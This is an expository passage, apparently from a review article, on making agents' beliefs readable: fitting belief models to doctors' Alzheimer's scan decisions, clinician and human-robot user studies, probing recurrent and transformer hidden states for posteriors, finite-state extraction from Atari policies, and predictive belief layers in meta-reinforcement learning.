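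Both figures compare doctors with the typical doctor in the data, because the model has learned that doctor's policy. They also depend on the scan's purpose. One of the clinicians Hüyük and colleagues consulted objected that guidelines recommend MRI to exclude other causes of impairment, including ones that need surgery, and that a review had found MRI unreliable for early diagnosis of dementia. The model has no state for a brain tumour, so a scan that rules one out can look unnecessary.

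The policy formula is also limited. With two actions, it gives only one boundary, a straight line across the triangle. A test is often most useful when the doctor is unsure, as listening is in the tiger problem, but a single straight line can't reproduce that pattern. If the formula makes "no scan" the likelier choice both when the doctor is sure the patient is normal and when the doctor is sure of impairment, it also makes "no scan" likelier for every mixture of the two.

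INTERPOLE predicted the doctors' orders about as well as a recurrent network that Hüyük and colleagues trained to imitate the doctors. Its Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.17 against the network's 0.18. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.60 against 0.61. This area is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen visit with a scan than to one without, so guessing scores 0.5 and neither model did well. The recurrent network may have been a weak one. In *Contextualized Policy Recovery*, Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues (2024) trained a plain recurrent network on nearly the same patients and reached an area of 0.72, while ordinary logistic regression reached 0.66. The two groups prepared the data slightly differently, but the size of the gap suggests that making INTERPOLE readable reduced its accuracy somewhat.

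### What the clinicians preferred

Hüyük and colleagues surveyed nine clinicians from four countries, without telling them which method was being evaluated. The first question presented one patient's history in three forms: the latest visit only, the full table of tests and results, and the path of the fitted belief through the triangle. All nine chose the path. The second question compared INTERPOLE's decision regions with a reward function that another method had inferred from the same data, and seven of the nine preferred the regions.

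For each question, the clinicians read a hypothesis about the case and judged which display expressed it most readily. This tests how well a display communicates a conclusion someone has already reached. The clinicians did not have to find an error or predict a decision, and none of them saw a recurrent hidden state.

The clinician who objected to the use of MRI, for example, rejected the hypothesis that a scan had made the patient's impairment apparent. The clinician said the impairment had become apparent when the patient's dementia rating reached 3.0 at month 24, but still chose the triangle as the best expression of the hypothesis. The raw table includes the rating that contradicts the hypothesis, whereas the path shows only the rating's effect on the belief. Another clinician said the path was the clearest illustration but conveyed the least data.

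In a later survey, clinicians did see a recurrent memory. Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *POETREE*, propose a decision tree that changes from visit to visit as the patient's history builds up. They asked five UK clinicians to score several models out of ten for how well they could understand the decision process. The table sets these scores beside each model's area under the ROC curve on the Alzheimer's data, in Pace and colleagues' own tests:

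| Model | Clinicians' score | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree without patient history | 9.3 | 0.53 |
| POETREE | 8.3 | 0.62 |
| INTERPOLE | 7.3 | 0.44 |
| Recurrent network | 0.3 | 0.59 |

The recurrent network's score is unsurprising, since the clinicians saw its memory as eight unlabelled decimals per visit. A probe might have translated those decimals into named concepts, but the survey did not include one. The top score for understanding is more informative, because it went to a tree that has no memory and predicts doctors' orders barely better than chance.

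Pace and colleagues also found that about 6.7% of patients had a late scan, close to INTERPOLE's 6.5%. Their tree has no belief over disease states, so an auditor may not need one to find these cases.

### Two explanations of one doctor

A belief inferred from behaviour can be easy to read and still be the wrong explanation. Hüyük and colleagues show this with a simulated doctor whose beliefs they know. The patient is equally likely to be healthy or ill, and the doctor repeats a test until confident enough to make a diagnosis. The test misses 40% of ill patients and wrongly flags 40% of healthy ones, but the doctor thinks it misses only 20%. If the first two results are negative, the doctor usually declares the patient healthy.

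After two negative results, the doctor is 90% confident that the patient is healthy. The doctor believes a negative result is 0.6/0.2 = 3 times as likely from a healthy patient as from an ill one, so two of them turn even odds into 9 to 1. With the true error rates, each negative result multiplies the odds by only 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and two of them give 69%.

INTERPOLE correctly placed the doctor's threshold near 90%. A rival method first estimated how the test really behaves, then fitted the doctor's decisions to the resulting beliefs, and placed the threshold near 70%. Both models predict that the doctor stops after two negative results, but their thresholds point to different remedies. A 70% threshold suggests a careless doctor who should demand more certainty, while a 90% threshold suggests a careful one who should be told how often the test misses the disease. The 69% figure is the correct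 posterior and the one that matters to the patient, but the doctor never held that belief.

The two explanations diverge when test results are mixed, so records can distinguish them. One negative and one positive result cancel out under the true error rates but leave the biased doctor 60% confident that the patient is healthy. INTERPOLE still needed more than the records of 1,000 simulated patients, so Hüyük and colleagues also gave it the correct starting belief, transition probabilities and $\eta$. They fixed the starting belief because they had found in training that changes in it could offset changes in the error rates, leaving the fit the same.

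For the Alzheimer's patients, the algorithm also had to estimate the starting belief and the transition probabilities, and there is no record of what the doctors believed. A path through the triangle could therefore be as misleading as the 70% threshold, and the clinicians surveyed had no way to tell. Hüyük and colleagues partly accept this, since they present the method as a description of how doctors effectively behave and don't claim it identifies real intentions.

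### From observations to beliefs

Deuschel and colleagues object that INTERPOLE doesn't explain how the belief relates to what the doctor observed earlier. This is mistaken as a criticism of the model, because the update rule is explicit. For the Alzheimer's data, $T$ has 18 entries and $O$ has 72, and anyone with those two tables can recompute every step of the path, as the auditor did for the fund.

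The objection is a fair criticism of the display, however. One clinician in the first survey could not tell how the dots in the triangle had been computed, and the clinicians Pace and colleagues consulted also found it unclear how observations led to beliefs. A better display might label each move with the result that caused it and the probability of that result in each state. It would still explain only the model fitted to the doctor, and the real doctor may reason differently.

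In Deuschel and colleagues' own method, Contextualized Policy Recovery, a recurrent network processes the patient's history at each visit and produces the weights of a simple linear formula, which converts the current observations into the probability of an action. The weights make the effect of each current observation readable. In intensive-care data, they show that high creatinine, a possible sign of kidney damage, lowers the probability of continuing antibiotics. The method scores 0.72 on the Alzheimer's data, the same as the plain recurrent network. But an auditor who wants to know why the weights changed between visits still has to inspect a hidden state. A second version breaks the prediction down into a contribution from every past observation, with little loss of accuracy, although recurrent networks still set the weights.

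### Catching a robot's mistakes

In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) tested whether displayed beliefs improve decisions, using an online task with right answers. Participants searched buildings with a simulated robot, which scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous. Putting on protective gear took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal. Some participants received only the robot's verdict, while others also received its belief as a percentage, such as "78% confident". For half of the groups, the robot had a faulty camera, so it sometimes declared a building safe when there were gunmen inside.

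With the faulty robot, participants made the right choice 71.9% of the time without the percentage and 91.9% of the time with it. The analysis covered 202 people in eight groups and excluded 18 others with incomplete data. All 18 were in groups that received some explanation, so excluding them may have slightly raised those groups' scores. With a robot that was always right, the percentage brought no significant gain. For that robot, a companion paper, *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), reports 93.4% correct choices without the percentage and 87.8% with it, a difference that was also not significant.

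The percentage helped because the robot had more than one sensor. When the camera detected nobody but the microphone picked up a suspicious conversation, the robot's confidence fell, which warned participants about the verdicts most likely to be wrong. The fund with the dead alarm had no second sensor, so a percentage would have given no such warning.

Another group saw the individual reports from the camera, microphone and chemical sensor instead of a percentage. They made the right choice 87.0% of the time, not significantly different from the rate in the percentage group. So with three sensors to read, the observations served people about as well as the belief did. The observations could also help people identify the broken part by showing that the camera's reports kept conflicting with the microphone's, which a single percentage can't show. Yet participants who saw the percentage rated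 their understanding of the robot's decisions at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 3.7 for those who saw only the verdict. Wang and colleagues call this concerning, and they acknowledge that they measured only how well people felt they understood.

Such ratings may partly reflect how well the task went. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, reanalysed data from the same testbed, where the robot followed a fixed script and outcomes differed only because of people's own choices. People who chose correctly more often rated the same robot as more benevolent and more principled. In the study with the belief-based robot, people whose share of correct choices was 20 percentage points higher rated its benevolence about 0.6 points higher on the seven-point scale. These ratings concern the robot's character, but ratings of understanding could easily have the same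 bias.

People can also misread an action that follows sensibly from the belief. In the *HARPS* (2021) experiments, participants reported observations to a drone that used its belief to plan its search for a target. Many became frustrated because the drone seemed to ignore them. It had used their reports, but it sometimes flew to cut off the target's escape routes instead of going straight to the place they mentioned.

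More recent user studies have tested people on what agents did rather than on what the agents believed. *AgentGUI* (2026) measured how quickly and accurately eight people could find facts in the logs of long-running agents. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested with 16 people whether a new interface helps users detect and correct a spreadsheet agent's actions. Researchers could test displayed beliefs in the same way, by planting an error like the biased doctor's and comparing how many clinicians find it using the triangle with how many find it using the raw table.

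## Can the belief be read out of a recurrent hidden state?

The five clinicians who rated a recurrent network 0.3 out of ten saw eight unlabelled decimals per visit, with no decoder to interpret them. In small problems where researchers can compute the correct belief, they have often recovered much of it, and sometimes nearly all of it, from the activations of networks that nobody trained to hold beliefs. This is the best argument for recurrent hidden states, because it suggests that an auditor can make them readable after training.

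### How a probe works

Suppose an auditor has a recurrent policy that trades in the fund's market, and wants to know whether its memory contains the probability of stress. The auditor runs the policy in a simulated market. At every step, they store the hidden state $h_t$ next to the belief $b_t$ that the exact filter computes from the same alarms. They then fit a probe that predicts the belief from the hidden state, usually a linear one:

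$$\hat{b}_t = W h_t + c.$$

The auditor chooses the $W$ and $c$ that minimise the squared error, then tests the probe on new runs and calculates $R^2$, the share of the belief's variance that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average belief scores 0.

Researchers deliberately use weak probes. If the network merely stored the last fifty alarms and silences, a large neural network used as a probe could learn to run the filter on that list and return the correct belief, even though the policy had never computed it. A linear probe can't easily do this, so its success is better evidence that the policy's own network computed the belief. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) gives a reason to expect a linear form: the probability of the next observation is a weighted sum of the beliefs. The fund, for example, expects an alarm with probability $0.2(1-b^-)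 + 0.7\,b^-$. If a network stores the belief in a linear form, it can also compute its predictions with a weighted sum.

A linear probe can distort a belief that the hidden state encodes nonlinearly. The tiger controller stores how many more times it has heard the tiger on one side than on the other, a number from −2 to 2. The best straight line from this count to the belief that the tiger is on that side has an $R^2$ of 0.97 if the five values are equally common. But the line gives 76% where the correct belief is 85%, and 102% where it is 97%. A logistic curve would recover the belief exactly, but the auditor has to think to try one.

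### Measuring information without choosing a probe

Lambrechts and colleagues avoided the choice of curve by estimating *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(h;b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(h,b)}{p(h)\,p(b)}\right].$$

The mutual information between the hidden state and the belief is zero if the two are independent. If there are 102 equally likely beliefs and the hidden state determines which one is correct, it is $\log_2 102$, or about 6.67 bits.

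Nobody knows these probability densities for a trained network, so Lambrechts and colleagues used an estimator called MINE. It trains a second network, $F$, to score pairs of hidden states and beliefs. True pairs come from the same moment in the same run, while false pairs combine a hidden state with a belief drawn at random. For any scoring function,

$$I(h;b) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[F] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{false}}\left[e^{F}\right].$$

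Training $F$ to raise the right-hand side pushes the estimate up towards the true value. With natural logarithms, dividing by $\ln 2$ gives bits.

The method measures mutual information, which captures any kind of dependence, and this limits its use to an auditor. A memory that lists every past observation has as much mutual information with the belief as one that stores the belief's probabilities directly. A high score therefore means that an auditor could in principle recover the belief from the memory, but it doesn't show how.

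### Agents trained on reward

The networks in this study learned to predict the total discounted reward from taking each action and acting optimally afterwards. The agent took the action with the highest predicted total. The training made no use of beliefs. Lambrechts and colleagues tested five kinds of recurrent cell: the widely used LSTM and GRU, a simplified cell called the MGU, and two "bistable" cells, the BRC and nBRC, whose units can settle at either of two values.

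The first task, the T-Maze, is a corridor with a crossroads at the end. At the start, the agent observes whether the treasure lies up or down from the crossroads, and it has to remember this until it gets there. In a stochastic version, the agent moves in a random direction 30% of the time. In the second task, Mountain Hike, the agent tries to reach the top of a hilly map quickly while staying on high ground, but it observes only a noisy measure of its altitude. In a harder version, it also doesn't know which way it is facing.

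Mutual information rose during training in every task, and the networks with more of it tended to earn more reward:

| Task | Linear correlation with reward | Rank correlation with reward |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Stochastic T-Maze | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Some of this correlation is expected because two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither affects the other. Differences between cells are better evidence of a link. For example, the LSTM performed poorly on both measures in the T-Mazes.

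In the shorter maze, the best networks reached about 6.5 of a possible 6.67 bits, so their memories determined the belief almost completely. No network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. But the total doesn't show which information is missing. The 102 states are 51 positions in each of two layouts. A network whose memory always encoded its position but not the treasure's location would score 5.67 bits, above that 5-bit minimum, yet its choice at the crossroads would be no better than chance.

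The agent only has to keep walking and remember one direction, so the networks probably tracked their position because they were predicting reward. The treasure is worth 4 and the discount factor is 0.98, so the correct prediction rises from about 1.5 at the start of the corridor to 4 at the crossroads. Lambrechts and colleagues note that predicting these values generally takes a richer memory than acting optimally. A network trained only to choose actions might therefore hold less of the belief.

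They also added variables that had no effect on the reward, each following a random walk that the agent observed with noise. As training went on, the GRU's hidden state carried less information about these variables and more about the relevant ones, and both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. But with four irrelevant variables in the T-Maze, the hidden state still held more bits about them than about the maze, because four random walks contain much more information. An auditor who measured only the total information in the hidden state could therefore get a figure that mostly reflected irrelevant variables.

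All these figures come from situations that the agent's own policy leads to. When Lambrechts and colleagues made the agents act more randomly, the hidden states still carried information about the belief, but less as the randomness increased. Auditors often care most about unusual situations, where the belief read out of the hidden state is likely to be less accurate.

### Networks trained to predict reward

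Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, fitted linear probes to networks that never chose actions and only predicted future reward. Neuroscientists had given the same tasks to mice. In these tasks, an odour signals that a drink will probably arrive 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. The drink always came in one version but failed to come 10% of the time in the other, which left it uncertain after an odour whether a reward was coming. The correct belief covers 25 states, which mostly record how much time has passed.

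Twelve GRU networks, each with 50 units, learned each version of the task. After training, a linear probe explained 61% of the belief's variance when the drink always came and 67% when it sometimes didn't. Before training, the same probe explained 38% and 41%, which is a reason to compare any probe's score with an untrained baseline. Training clearly made the hidden state more like a belief, but the probe still left a third or more of the variance unexplained.

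Hennig and colleagues then varied the number of units. Networks with only two units predicted reward well, and their prediction errors matched those of a model using the exact belief. But their memories were much less like beliefs, and the probe recovered less of the belief from them. A network can predict well without a readable belief because the correct prediction in these tasks is a weighted sum of the 25 probabilities, and the network can track that sum without keeping all 25.

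They also studied how the hidden state changes over time. If no drink arrives within 2.8 seconds of the odour, the belief should return to "waiting for the next odour". Networks trained with some drinks missing returned to their resting state at about the right time, while those trained with a drink after every odour took longer. Every trained network, like the exact belief, also took longer to return to rest after an odour than after a drink, but the untrained networks did not. This difference distinguished trained from untrained networks more reliably than the linear probe did.

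In another task, the drink was small for five trials and could be large for the next five. The hidden state settled in a different place for each size, so an observer could tell which block the network was in. But if nothing happened for much longer than in training, the hidden state drifted to the same place after either size, whereas the exact beliefs would have remained different. An auditor who tested only pauses of ordinary length would miss this.

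### Belief geometry in transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) report the most striking readout in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a small transformer to predict the next letter in sequences of A, B and C generated by Mess3, a process with three hidden states. An observer who knows the process can compute the probability of each hidden state after any sequence and plot the three probabilities as a point in a triangle. Together, the points for all sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

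Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64 activations to the three probabilities, and the mapped points formed the fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, or typical errors of one or two percentage points. Flexible fitting can produce almost any pattern, so they ran controls. A map fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each was paired with the wrong sequence, the map sent every point to the middle of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

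The belief may be spread across layers. A second process has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. No single layer held the full belief, but a probe on all the layers together recovered it. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched the correct distances with an $R^2$ of 0.95, against 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. An auditor who looked only at the last layer would have concluded that the network didn't distinguish beliefs with the same next-symbol probabilities.

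Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues followed this up in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025) by working out how a one-layer transformer computes the belief. A filter updates step by step, while a transformer's attention mechanism looks at all past symbols at once and adds up their contributions. They found that attention first builds a simplified belief,

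$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s \le d}\big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\big],$$

where $S_d$ is the current hidden state and $z_s$ the symbol at step $s$. Each symbol moves the belief on its own, as if the others had not occurred, and older symbols count for less. The next part of the network, an ordinary feed-forward layer, then bends the result into something close to the correct posterior.

The simplified belief can be quite wrong. In one setting, each hidden state emits its own symbol 60% of the time and persists with probability 70%. After a long run of the same symbol, adding the contributions gives a 93% probability for the matching state, while Bayes' rule gives 82%. A probe placed after attention would decode an overconfident belief, while one placed a layer later would decode a nearly correct one. The number of attention heads also mattered when the hidden state tended to change at every step: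 a transformer with one head captured only part of the belief and predicted worse, and a second head fixed this.

These results don't transfer directly to agents, because the networks predict symbols and do not choose actions. To predict a whole sequence well, a network has to keep every distinction that will ever affect a future symbol, whereas an agent can forget any that doesn't affect its reward. Even for prediction, Shai and colleagues point out that a network isn't guaranteed to represent the belief linearly, since a hand-built transformer solves the second process perfectly without doing so. They studied processes with three to five hidden states, and they expect the full belief for realistic data to have more dimensions than the network can hold.

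### When the memory mixes estimates with stakes

An agent in the tiger problem with one decision left needs to know only whether its belief is below 10%, above 90% or in between. If training leaves it with a memory that holds only this, no probe can recover whether the belief was 55% or 85%. A probe can at best return an average for the middle range. The agent earns no less reward with this memory, so training on reward does not favor a more detailed one.

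According to Leeftink and colleagues, an agent in continuous control needs the value gradient, or *co-state*, which measures how steeply the future cost changes with the state. They regard this account as nested within the usual belief account, because the belief contains all the information the memory could use and the co-state is the part that the action requires.

Their case of linear dynamics and quadratic costs shows what this does to a readout. The lowest achievable future cost from state $x$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}x^\top P x$ plus a constant, so its gradient is $Px$, and the agent puts its estimate $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$:

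$$h = P\hat{x}, \qquad u = -R^{-1}B^\top h,$$

where $u$ is the action, $B$ describes how actions affect the state and $R$ sets the cost of acting. The estimate never has to appear on its own.

Take a cart with a mass of one kilogram on a track, whose state is its distance from a target and its velocity. Suppose the cost at each moment is half the sum of the squared distance, squared velocity and squared force. Then

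$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1.73 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.73 \end{pmatrix},$$

and a cart that estimates it is one metre away and standing still has the memory (1.73, 1). An auditor who knows $P$ can invert it and recover the estimate. Now suppose the designer makes squared distance count four times as much. The same estimate produces the memory (4.47, 2). A probe fitted to the old controller would decode this as a cart 2.9 metres away, moving towards the target at half a metre per second. The agent's estimate has not changed at all, only what it stands to lose. The memory also leaves out how uncertain the estimate is, because the best action in this special case doesn't depend on it.

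Leeftink and colleagues tested whether training on reward produces such memories. Their agents had to bring an oscillating system to rest while observing only one of its two variables. They computed the optimal co-states numerically and fitted linear probes to predict them from the hidden states of six kinds of recurrent cell, with ten training runs each. As a benchmark for a memory that perfectly tracks the state and nothing else, they also predicted the co-state linearly from the true state, which gave an $R^2$ of 0.87 on the optimal trajectories.

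With reward alone, five of the six cell types were at or below the benchmark. Only S6, a recent cell whose update depends on its input, was clearly above it, by 0.05, while the LSTM was 0.14 below. Probes for the state itself reached between 0.81 and 0.96. Most of the hidden states therefore looked like estimates of the state, which would help an auditor who wants to read them that way. When Leeftink and colleagues added a training objective that pulled the hidden state towards the co-state, all but one type clearly exceeded the benchmark, and the state also became easier to decode.

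The benchmark doesn't cleanly separate the two accounts. The optimal co-state in this task is a nonlinear function of the state, so a network that stored a few nonlinear functions of its state estimate could beat a linear prediction without representing costs.

### Turning the network into a machine

Another approach doesn't look for beliefs. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) convert the network into a finite-state machine, a diagram in which each state has an action and each observation leads to a next state. The tiger controller with its count of −2 to 2 is an example. The conversion has four steps:

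1. Run the trained policy and record its hidden states and its processed observations.
2. Train two small networks that compress these vectors into codes, in which every unit is −1, 0 or 1, and expand them again.
3. Insert the compressors into the policy, so that all memory and all observations pass through the codes. If performance drops, train the combined network to imitate the original.
4. Run it again, list which code follows which, and merge states that behave identically.

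In synthetic tasks where the correct machine was known, Koul and colleagues recovered it exactly in 11 of 12 settings. On the Atari game Pong, the hidden-state code had 64 or more units and so a huge number of possible values, but fewer than 400 occurred, and merging left three or four states. In one three-state version, the current observation alone determined the action, so the policy seemed to use no memory. In Bowling, the machine played a fixed sequence of moves regardless of what was on the screen, which was not obvious from watching it.

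The conversion worked less well in two other games. In Breakout, the score fell from 773 to about 400, partly because the converted policy failed to press the fire button after clearing the first board. Koul and colleagues traced the drop to moments like this one, which are rare within a game and which the compressors reproduced poorly. An auditor relying on the machine would have a wrong account of that situation.

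Small machines can also be hard to understand. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found that merging states grouped together game situations that look completely different to a person. They went back to the unmerged machines, some with over 2,000 states, and simplified only the drawing, for example by replacing a long unbranched sequence with one arrow. This left the *decision points*, where the next state depends on the observation. They tested each decision point by deleting all its branches but one.

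In all seven Atari games, researchers could remove every choice that depended on an observation without lowering the score. The games were deterministic, so the same moves always led to the same frames, and the agents could in effect play from memory with the screen switched off. For Pong, this contradicts the earlier explanation, in which the machine used observations without memory, yet both machines get a perfect score. An auditor couldn't tell from logs of ordinary games which explanation is right, and would have to change the game to see which one still holds.

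In tasks with more randomness, the observations did matter, and the machines were harder to shrink. The machine for a lunar lander still had 184 decision points and 1,387 states after pruning in one setting. Merging reduced another version to 19 states but lowered its score from 205 to 147. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (2024) adds that even a small machine can contain a large table of actions in each state, and replaces the tables with decision trees that give exactly the same actions. Textbook treatments of partially observed problems, such as *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), also include the compression technique.

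Unlike a probe, this conversion doesn't require knowing the correct beliefs. When it works, it also gives the auditor a complete rule for predicting the agent's actions, which a probe does not. But the states are unlabeled, so someone has to work out what "state 197" represents by looking at the situations in which it occurs.

### What the auditor has to know already

Training a probe for the belief requires correct beliefs as targets, and computing those requires the transition and observation probabilities. Lambrechts and colleagues chose problems with known models for this reason, and Shai and colleagues acknowledge that computing the correct beliefs becomes intractable as the process grows. An auditor who has a model of the environment could get the correct belief by running the exact filter alongside the agent. The probe adds evidence about whether the agent's own memory contains that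 belief. Testing whether the policy uses it requires changing the activations.

The auditor can train the probe on true states instead of beliefs, so a simulator is enough to supply the targets. The probe outputs a probability for each state and is rewarded for giving high probability to the true one. Hennig and colleagues did this, and their trained networks scored close to the exact belief, which has the highest achievable average score. Zhao and colleagues evaluate their hand-built memory by how often its largest entry picks the wrong state, and show that this error can vanish when transitions are nearly deterministic. That is a good test of memory, but an auditor also needs the probabilities, because a best guess doesn't show how confident the agent is.

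A probe fitted in a simulator depends on the simulator's assumptions. If the fund's auditor fits a probe in a simulated market where the alarm works, but the real alarm is dead, an accurate probe on a policy trained in that simulator will show a low probability of stress, just as the filter did. To fit a probe for the Alzheimer's patients, the auditor would need a confirmed disease state at each visit, but the records contain only test scores and orders.

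The easiest targets for a probe are the next observations, which are already in the log. An auditor who knows nothing about regimes could fit a probe that predicts from the fund's hidden state whether the alarm will sound. If the probe predicts a 45% chance, the probability of stress at the next step is 50%, but this conversion uses the alarm rates of 20% and 70%. Without those rates, the auditor can tell what the hidden state implies about the alarm but not what it implies about the market.

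## Does a learned belief layer hold the correct posterior?

A probe for the next alarm needs no model of the market, because the log already records the alarms. A designer can also use these records during training, to teach the network to predict its next observation. One small layer supplies the predictions and is the policy's only input. Designers hope that a layer must contain the belief to predict well. Tests on problems with a computable posterior mostly support this, but they also show that an ordinary recurrent network often contains the same belief, mixed with other information.

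### Training a layer to predict

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, build such an agent from three parts:

1. The *encoder* is a recurrent network with 256 units. It takes in each observation, reward and previous action, and computes the belief layer from its hidden state. The layer has between 4 and 16 numbers, depending on the task. Half of them are means and half are variances, and together they describe a probability distribution over some hidden variables $m_t$.
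2. Two *decoders* take a random draw of $m_t$ and the agent's action, and predict the next observation and the next reward.
3. The policy chooses the action from the belief layer alone.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoders to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(o_{t+1} \mid m_t, a_t) + \log p(r_{t+1} \mid m_t, a_t)\big] - 0.01\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, q_{t-1}),$$

where $q_t$ is the distribution that the layer describes at step $t$. The first part rewards accurate predictions. The last term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It makes every change to the layer costly, so the layer should change only when the change improves the predictions. The reward that the agent earns trains the policy but not the encoder.

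In the fund's market, the alarm sounds with probability $0.2 + 0.5\,b^-$, so a layer that predicts it correctly has to contain the probability of stress in some form. This does not hold in general, because the objective covers only the next observation. Two beliefs can agree about that observation but differ about later ones, as in the process with 36 beliefs that Shai and colleagues studied. The penalty also differs from a real filter. If a tiger switches doors 10% of the time, a 97% belief should fall to about 88% before the agent hears anything, but the penalty favours leaving it at 97%. The penalty's weight is only 0.01, so this difference probably matters little.

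Earlier designs differ mainly in what shapes the layer. Igl, Zintgraf and colleagues (*Deep Variational Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, 2018) represent the belief by weighted samples, called particles, from a learned model. They train the model on prediction and reward together so that it suits the policy. Hefny, Marinho and colleagues (*Recurrent Predictive State Policy Networks*, 2018) define the state as a forecast of the next few observations given the next few actions. The state therefore has a fixed meaning, but it refers to observations rather than to hidden conditions such as stress. Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (*The Wasserstein Believer*, 2023) learn an approximate belief update with theoretical guarantees. Their Wasserstein Belief Updater needs the true state during training, and its beliefs are about the states of a learned model.

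### A test in two directions

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) introduced the test that Kuo and colleagues use. They trained recurrent networks on many versions of the same task, such as predicting the flips of coins with different biases. The weights stay fixed after training, so the network can adapt to a new coin only through its memory. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct belief about the coin depends only on the numbers of heads and tails so far. After two heads and a tail, in any order, the correct probability that the next flip is heads is 60%.

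On ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, which are choices between two slot machines with unknown payouts, the trained networks behaved almost exactly like the *Bayes-optimal agent*, which holds the correct belief and acts on it in the best way. Mikulik and colleagues then asked whether the two agents also had equivalent memories. Their method, *state machine simulation*, has three steps:

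1. Give both agents the same inputs and record their states.
2. Train one network to predict the correct belief from the agent's state and another to predict the agent's state from the belief. Measure the errors on new runs.
3. Insert each predicted state into the agent it belongs to, and compare the resulting output with that of the other agent.

Predicting the belief from the agent's memory tests whether the memory contains enough information, and predicting the memory from the belief tests whether it contains anything more. Small errors in both directions mean that the two are equivalent. For example, a memory that lists every coin flip in order contains enough, because the belief can be computed from the number of heads and tails. But the list can't be reconstructed from the belief, because heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads all lead to the same belief.

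The trained networks did well when the test mapped their states to beliefs, but when it mapped beliefs to states, the outputs did not always match. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more than the belief, such as the order of the flips, since nothing in training discourages this. Some of the mismatch may also come from the method. To insert a belief into a network, the researchers set only the two to four main directions in which its state varies and left the rest at their averages. These cover 88% to 97% of the variance, so anything the network did with the remainder was lost.

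### Does predictive training help?

Kuo and colleagues compared their predictive agent with a recurrent agent that has the same encoder and a layer of the same size but no decoders. Reward alone trains this ordinary agent. They used six families of tasks, with ten settings in all:

- a two-armed bandit with fixed payout rates;
- a dynamic bandit, in which each machine switches between two payout rates (three settings);
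- the tiger problem, with a hearing accuracy of 80% or 70%;
- a moving tiger that switches doors 10% of the time, with the same two accuracies;
- an "oracle" bandit, in which one of eleven machines reveals which of the others pays best;
- a cart that has to work out from noisy rewards which end of a track is its goal.

The table gives the mean squared errors, in hundredths, for the two agents' small layers in eight of these settings.

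| Task | Belief predicted from layer: ordinary agent | Belief predicted from layer: predictive agent | Layer predicted from belief: ordinary agent | Layer predicted from belief: predictive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Dynamic bandit, identical machines | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| Dynamic bandit, unequal payouts | 0.34 | 0.93 | 3.49 | 1.45 |
| Tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
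| Tiger, 70% accuracy | 0.09 | 0.30 | 4.51 | 2.97 |
| Moving tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Cart | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

Kuo and colleagues conclude from both directions together that the predictive agent's layer is closer to the correct belief. Most of its advantage is in the last two columns, so the predictive layer contains less information besides the belief. An auditor who only wanted to read off the tiger's probable location would do at least as well with the ordinary agent.

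The last two columns also warrant some caution, because a layer with small values automatically has a small prediction error unless its values are rescaled. Mikulik and colleagues rescaled the states before comparing them, but Kuo and colleagues don't say whether they did.

Kuo and colleagues do not identify what else the ordinary layer contains. It could be the time, since that layer also has to support a forecast of the remaining reward, which in a 30-step game depends on how many steps are left. The belief they use as the standard leaves out the time, so some of the "extra" information may be useful.

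### Where only the predictive agent succeeded

Both agents approached the best possible return in eight of the ten settings. Only the predictive agent did so in the other two, the moving tiger with 70% accuracy and the oracle bandit.

In the oracle bandit, one of ten machines pays 5 and the others pay 1. An eleventh machine, the oracle, pays a tenth of the good machine's number, so a payout of 0.3 means machine 3 is the good one. The agent has six pulls. If it pulls the oracle once and the good machine five times, it earns 25.55 on average, before discounting. If it instead tries the ten machines in turn until it finds the good one, then keeps pulling that one, it earns 14.4 on average. The ordinary agent learned to pull the oracle first but did not use that information consistently.

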